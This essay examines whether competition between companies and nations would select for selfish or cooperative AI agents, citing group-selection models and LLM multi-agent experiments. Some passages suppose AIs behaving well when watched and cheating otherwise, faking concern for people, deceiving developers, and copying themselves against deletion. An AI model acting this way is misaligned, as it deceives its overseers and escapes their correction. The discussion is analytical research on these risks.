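Companies clearly vary, and some do much better than others. Retention is less straightforward. Evolutionary economists compare a company's routines, its established ways of working, to genes, but Harré (2025) notes in *From Firms to Computation* that such knowledge passes between organisations as well as down the generations. In an essay on Read the Sequences, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky grants that corporations compete, die and occasionally spin off new ones, but argues that competition and replication are not enough for evolution, because a new company must also resemble its parent in whatever made the parent successful.

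Companies often don't evolve by natural selection, because they can't reproduce faithfully. If they could, all of today's companies might descend from a single superb company of 50 years ago. Gwern explains in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that this hasn't happened because companies consist of people, and nobody can copy people.

AI could remove this obstacle. In *What fully automated firms will look like*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines companies that copy their best workers and whole teams that work well together. A successful company could then found others almost exactly like itself. Patel gives his picture of such companies a 25% chance of being roughly right. He also wonders whether one company might take over the entire economy, leaving it no competitors.

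Nations fit the pattern of natural selection less well than companies do. There are few of them, they rarely split or die, and they copy one another's laws and weapons. Boudry and Friederich list human societies, along with empires, as marginal cases. But a nation or company doesn't need descendants for its AIs to become more common. It can grow, or others can imitate it.

But imitation can weaken group selection by erasing the differences between groups. Suppose there are five companies of equal size, two with only cooperative agents and three with only selfish ones. All of a cooperator's colleagues are cooperators, and none of a selfish agent's are, so the difference between these proportions, which stands in for relatedness in Hamilton's rule, is 1. Cooperation then spreads if its benefit is greater than its cost.

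If each company replaces half its agents with a random mixture from all five, the cooperative companies drop to 70% cooperators and the selfish ones rise to 20%. The average cooperator is then in a company with 55% cooperators, and the average selfish agent is in one with 30%. This difference has shrunk to 0.25, so the benefit must be more than four times the cost for cooperation to spread. If a company instead copied a rival's entire team, all its agents would still be alike, and the benefit would still only have to exceed the cost.

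### A model of companies with AI agents

Harré extends the Price equation to companies that employ both humans and AIs:

w̄ Δπ̄ = Cov_g(w, π) + E_g[Cov_h(w, π)] + E_g[Cov_ai(w, π)] + cross terms

Here π is performance, w is fitness, and the subscripts g, h and ai stand for companies, humans and AIs. The equation separates selection between companies from selection among the humans and among the AIs inside them. The cross terms cover cases where the performance of humans correlates with the fitness of AIs, or the reverse, as when managers gain influence because their AIs do well.

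Companies can also change what selection favours inside them. In Harré's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players spends one year less in jail by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both cooperate. He adds a penalty that grows with each offence. If it grows by 0.4 years each time, it reaches 1.2 years on the third offence, which is more than the year saved by betraying, so cooperating becomes the better choice. A company that punished its agents in this way could stop selfish ones from spreading.

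Such rules can spread from company to company. In Harré's model, a set of rules becomes more common if its fitness is above average:

rate of change in a rule set's share = its share × (its fitness − average fitness)

If half the companies have rules with a fitness of 1.2 and the rest have rules with a fitness of 1, the average is 1.1, and the share of companies with the fitter rules initially grows by 5 percentage points per unit of time. Fitness depends on how well humans perform, how well AIs perform and how well the two complement each other, each with its own weight, minus the cost of enforcing the rules. If AIs did nearly all the work, the weight on human performance could fall close to zero, and rules that helped humans would spread only if they helped the company in some other way.

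This is closer to the kind of model Cowen asked for than anything in Hendrycks's paper. But it tracks performance, so it predicts selfishness only if selfish agents perform better.

### Five companies with a thousand agents each

Whether selection acts mainly within companies or between them depends heavily on how alike a company's agents are. Take five companies with 1,000 agents each. By Nowak's condition, cooperation can evolve only if

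b/c > 1 + 1,000/5 = 201

The fuller formula, with m − 2 in place of m, gives about 334. Neither number is reliable for so few groups, and real companies don't split in two whenever they reach a maximum size. But the reason the thresholds are so high is still relevant. A selfish agent that gets copied more than its colleagues can spread widely inside a large company, and competition among only five companies does little to stop it.

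If each company instead runs 1,000 identical copies of one agent and updates them all at once, a selfish variant cannot spread at the expense of other agents in the same company, because those agents do not vary. The within-group part of the Price equation is zero, and selection acts only between companies.

In the earlier example of two groups, an individual that cooperated gave up its one default offspring and added five to the group. With the same numbers, a company of cooperators would grow fivefold while a company of selfish agents stayed the same size. If two of five such companies were cooperative, the cooperators' share of all agents would rise from 40% to 77% in one generation. Their share would grow whenever cooperating added more offspring than it gave up, so the required ratio of offspring added to offspring given up falls from 201 to 1.

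Identical agents are not necessarily cooperative, though. Five companies that each use only one kind of agent can try at most five kinds at a time, and all of them might be selfish. If all five companies used the same agent, there would be no variation between companies either, and selection would have to act on the agent's suppliers or on successive versions of the agent.

Copies of one model may also become different as they work, because agents can collect different memories, instructions and tools. If a company then copies its most successful agent's memories into new agents, it reintroduces selection within the group, even though the underlying model is the same.

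Detailed records could show which case applies. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want developers of powerful agents to record how prompts, memories, tools and modified models descend from one another. They also propose checking whether agents can start new copies by themselves, pass on changes, and gain from rewards or market success.

Selection acts inside a company if its agents differ and it copies some more than others. If it favors agents that take computing time or credit from their colleagues, selfishness spreads within the company. Selection acts between companies if each company replaces all its agents at once and companies with better agents grow faster. If a trait instead spreads to rivals while every company stays about the same size, the companies are imitating one another.

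The records could also help settle whether AIs are still domesticated. AIs are domesticated if people's tests and preferences explain which agents get copied, even when competition shapes those preferences. Agents would be feral by Boudry and Friederich's own definition if they made copies nobody approved and kept spreading after people tried to delete them.

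## Whether cooperation among AIs would mean hostility to humans

If companies' AI collectives compete, and those whose agents work well together grow fastest, selection between groups would explain why agents help other members of their own collective. It would explain why they harm people only if collectives gained by harming outsiders, humans were among those outsiders, and humans contributed nothing that a collective would be worse off without.

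### Cooperation in experiments with selection

Several recent experiments examine the premise that selection between groups makes AI agents cooperative. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, simulated 512 people who each used an AI assistant based on a Claude, Gemini or GPT model. They asked each model to write "collective" and "selfish" strategies for three games and turn each strategy into a short program. In each generation, the assistants played in random groups of 4 or 64. Each simulated user then looked at one other user's payoff and was more likely to copy that user's model and attitude if the payoff was higher.

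After 2,000 generations, the average share of users with a collective attitude was as follows:

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Public goods: contributions double in value and all players share them equally | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk: everyone loses a benefit unless at least half contribute | 18% | 9% |
| Common pool: a shared resource regrows if players hold back | 56% | 19% |

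In the common pool game, on a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%), groups of 4 reached 91%, while groups of 64 reached only 15%.

Willis and colleagues think group selection probably explains why collective attitudes persisted in two of the games. If half of all agents are collective, about one in 16 groups of 4 will have only collective members, and such groups can earn far more than the rest. A group of 64 will almost never have only collective members. But group size also changes the incentives inside a group. In the public goods game, an agent that contributes 1 gets back 0.5 in a group of 4 but only 0.03 in a group of 64. Its net loss nearly doubles in the larger group, which would help selfish agents even without competition between groups.

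Celiktemel and colleagues compared the two kinds of selection more directly in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents* (2026), where the agents' written instructions evolved. According to a summary in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026), cooperation in that study collapsed under selection among individuals but was preserved under selection among groups.

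In a different experiment by Huynh and colleagues, six agents each started with 40 units and could contribute some to a shared pool over ten rounds. If the pool fell short of 120, a disaster might destroy everything they had kept. The researchers used the payoffs to calculate which models would spread if agents imitated higher earners. When the whole population was a single group of six, the model that contributed least did best, since whoever gives less than the others in a group ends up with more. At a 90% risk of disaster, groups reached the target 47% of the time under this selection, compared with 76% when models were picked at random. When 30 agents mixed at random in groups of six, a model that contributed exactly its fair share did best at moderate and high risk, because an agent's rivals then included members of other groups and it could gain from its own group's success.

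Cooperation can also survive without group selection. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found that models in populations of 12 stayed cooperative under selection when they played the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player in a two-player game can punish the other's betrayal directly, which is much harder in an anonymous group of 64.

### When harming outsiders pays

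None of these games contains outsiders whom a group could attack. Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles included them in a model of early human societies, *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* (2007). Each person in the model inherits two traits. They are either altruists, who help their group at a loss to themselves, or non-altruists, and they are either parochial, meaning hostile to other groups, or tolerant. Tolerant people benefit from peaceful dealings with other groups, such as trade, and parochial people miss out on these benefits.

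Only parochial altruists fight. Some of them die, but the group with more fighters tends to win, and its descendants replace the people it has defeated. Neither altruism nor hostility to outsiders could have spread alone. Altruists who don't fight lose ground inside their group, as in the two-group example, and hostile people who don't fight give up trade and get nothing in return. The traits could spread together because hostility led to wars that groups won through the self-sacrifice of their altruists. In the simulations, populations tended to settle either into frequent war with many parochial altruists or into peace with mostly tolerant non-altruists.

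Hostility between groups evolves only if conflicts are common enough to affect which groups survive, victory is worth more than the trade it replaces, and the groups do not mix so much that they become alike. Companies seldom meet these conditions, because they depend on customers and suppliers and the law forbids them to sabotage rivals. Armies come much closer, but an army's AIs would be fighting for their own country's people against another country's people and AIs.

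Even where attacks are possible, most of the benefit may go to bystanders. Suppose that every company is worth 100, and one spends 5 to destroy 20 of a rival's assets. If there are two companies, the attacker's share of the total rises from 50% to 54%. If there are five, its share stays at 20%. If there are ten, it falls from 10% to 9.7%, because the eight bystanders gain share without spending anything.

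Harming humans would benefit an AI collective only if humans held something it could use, such as land, electricity or computing power. Taking these could benefit the collective greatly, but it could benefit a single selfish AI just as much, so the danger does not depend on group selection or solidarity among AIs.

People can also suffer when no AI has evolved to harm them. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave arithmetic problems to 20 agents that differed only in their instructions. Whenever an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of the instructions of one of the most profitable agents. When the market fined agents for wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds. When it instead charged them for every token (a short piece of text) they wrote, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents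 that wrote less made more mistakes. In a control version without selection, accuracy rose to 67%, but the change was not statistically significant.

The agents never learned the market's rules, so they could not have been scheming. The market selected among individual agents, not groups. Customers got worse answers because the market rewarded thrift, and the thriftier agents happened to be less accurate. An AI collective could likewise harm people as a by-product of whatever made it successful.

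### Where the line between groups would fall

Hendrycks expects AIs to see one another as members of the same group. But competition between companies favours agents that help whoever succeeds or fails along with them. If a company has human employees, its AIs' group includes those employees and excludes a rival company's AIs. The same is true of nations.

AIs everywhere could come to share a fate, for instance if governments threatened to shut them all down. But group selection normally builds up a trait over many contests between groups that differ in it, and a struggle between one group of AIs and one group of humans would be only a single contest.

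A general preference for AIs could still arise as a side effect. Agents might evolve to help anything that resembles their colleagues in some way, such as writing style. They could then favor a rival's AIs over their own company's human staff. Researchers have looked for related biases in existing models, but their experiments don't involve selection, because they didn't copy or delete models based on the models' choices.

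Some of the biases in language models concern groups in general. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases* (2024), Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which are trained only to predict text, favoured the in-group and disparaged outsiders, as did some of the models trained further to follow instructions. The models probably learned this from human writing, where it is common.

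*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) put eight agents into two groups with arbitrary names and had them share out points over ten rounds. Agents did not leave their group for a richer one on their own initiative, even when moving was free, but many of those based on weaker models joined when the richer group invited them. If an arbitrary name is enough to create this loyalty, a company's name might be too, so AIs would not necessarily treat all other AIs as their group and humans as outsiders.

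The best evidence that AIs treat AIs and humans differently comes from *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025). In that study, five language models chose between two descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. According to a re-analysis in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), each of the five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while human judges chose them 36% of the time.

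Żatuchin also tested whether each model preferred its own text. Across the three kinds of item, models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than would be expected from the text's general appeal and their general preference for AI writing. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 4.6, so there may be no such preference. The models do share a preference for AI writing, including writing by competitors' models. This is closer to the division Hendrycks draws than to a division between companies.

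However, the experiment did not tell the models who had written which description. They may have preferred the AI-written ones for their style, or because they found them more informative. An earlier version of the paper, *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), called the result for scientific papers inconclusive because human assistants also chose GPT-4's abstracts in 60% of comparisons. A person who gets an AI to write an advertisement would also benefit from the bias as much as an AI seller would.

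*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) found that language models favour AI as a subject. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the models' salary estimates by about 10%. But people hold those jobs, so this bias favours some humans over others.

Selection could later amplify such biases. If AI purchasing agents keep choosing offers written by AIs, sellers who use AI will grow and others will imitate them. Human writers would then lose work, even though excluding them was not the purchasing agents' goal.

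### What humans might add to a group

Groups that include humans can survive competition if the humans contribute something. The evolutionary biologist Paul Rainey went further in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI* (2023), arguing that humans and AIs might become joint units of selection. Mitochondria, which supply human cells with energy, are a precedent. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently, but cell and mitochondria now reproduce together and cannot live apart, so selection acts on the combination.

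For group selection to favor cooperation between humans and AIs, some combinations of human and AI would have to do better than others, and their descendants would have to inherit the difference. For example, children might receive copies of the AI their parents had relied on. An AI that harmed its human partner would then reduce its own chances of being passed on.

Today's AIs are not selected jointly with particular groups of humans. A supplier can update the same model for millions of users at once, so the model's future depends on the market as a whole, and it could survive harming a few users. A company with its own staff and AI agents is more like a joint unit, but it can dismiss the staff if it does better without them. Joint selection also does not guarantee equality. Mitochondria have lost most of their genes, many of them to the cell's nucleus, and humans could likewise become the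 dependent partner.

People might contribute variety, according to Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*. In their model, people learn a skill by copying the best practitioner they can find. Most fall short, but a few surpass the person they copied, and the next generation learns from those few. Some people use AI as a "complement" that gives advice, and others use it as a "substitute" that does most of the work. Both uses reduce errors and make the results more alike, but substitution has the stronger effect.

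The two effects pull in opposite directions. Suppose that without AI the most common result is 4 points below the person copied, and that the results have a spread of 1. In one of the paper's settings, a complement reduces the shortfall by 20% and the spread by 5%, while a substitute halves both. The formula in the model then gives these results:

| | AI as complement | AI as substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
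| Average learner, compared with the person copied | 2.7 points worse | 1.7 points worse |
| Best of 300 learners, compared with the person copied | 2.8 points better | 1.1 points better |

People who use substitutes do better than their neighbours, so the neighbours imitate them. But a group that relies on substitutes improves more slowly, because it produces fewer outstanding results to learn from.

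In simulations of 1,000 people who could learn from anyone, substitutes took over. With three groups and 85% of learning kept within them, complements won in one example because the group that used them pulled ahead before substitutes could invade it. Over 100 runs with a range of boundary strengths, complements spread through the population only when more than about 90% of learning stayed within groups.

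This is a model of group selection, but the selection acts on how people use AI. It assumes that AI reduces variety, and it includes no group made up only of AIs. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a large population of different AI models might eventually supply the missing variety, and humans would then lose this advantage. Strong boundaries protect human skills in this model by keeping groups different, but they could also favor warriors, which in Choi and Bowles's model need lasting differences between groups.

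### Altruists that can recognise one another

In March 2023, a forum commenter who posts as EJT raised a different objection to Hendrycks, that altruism in the evolutionary sense can occur without motivational altruism, and vice versa. Motivational altruism, which EJT calls "functional", means caring about others' welfare for its own sake. Parents who love their children are motivational altruists, but caring for them spreads the parents' own genes. Someone who spends long hours babysitting a stranger's child only for the money has a selfish motive, but may be helping the stranger's genes at the expense of their own.

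An AI's tendency to spread does not show what it cares about. Hendrycks defines selfishness without reference to motives, but he also concludes that the most influential AIs will have "no motivation to cooperate with humans". EJT replies that people are more likely to keep and copy AIs that seem to care about them, so real concern for humans could raise an AI's fitness. This is the domestication argument applied to motives. An AI without such concern could fake it, but it would need to be patient, deceptive and aware of its situation, and people might weed it out before it developed all three traits.

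EJT also considers whether caring about people would put an AI at a competitive disadvantage. A selfish AI can behave well when watched and cheat when it isn't. But a caring AI need not follow strict rules of honesty either, and might deceive its developers to stop a dangerous AI from taking over. An AI that devotes all its resources to copying itself will also outgrow one that uses some of them to help people. But a caring AI could put copying first too and help people once the competition has died down, though this would waste some resources. These strategies would make caring AIs more competitive, but also harder to tell from selfish ones, which may likewise deceive people and put off helping them.

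Finally, EJT argues that group selection might be stronger among AIs than among animals. Egoists can get into a group of altruists by pretending to be altruists, or through a mutation in an altruist's offspring. AIs might be able to prevent both. If they could read one another's source code, they could recognise egoists and keep them out. And an AI trying to preserve its goals would make sure that any sub-agents it created shared them. Groups of altruists could then stay altruistic and outcompete groups of egoists.

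How easily altruism spreads depends on how accurate the inspections are. Suppose that altruists and egoists are equally common, inspections are right 90% of the time, and those who pass group together, as do those who fail. On average, an altruist's companions are 82% altruists and an egoist's are 18%. The difference of 0.64 replaces relatedness in Hamilton's rule, so altruism spreads if its benefit is more than about 1.6 times its cost. If inspections are right only 60% of the time, the difference shrinks to 0.04, and the benefit must be more than 25 times the cost.

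The source code of a current language model would reveal little about its motives. Its behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, which researchers can interpret only in part and many companies keep secret. The agents in Willis and colleagues' experiment are an exception, because each follows a short program that anyone could read. Copies of the same model could recognise one another without understanding how they work, but this would tell them only that they were alike.

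Humans have no source code, so a group that admitted only members whose source code it could inspect would have to exclude them, however kind they were. EJT expects AIs to care about humans because people will choose which AIs to copy. Without that choice, selection between groups could equally favour AIs that are devoted to one another and indifferent to everyone else.
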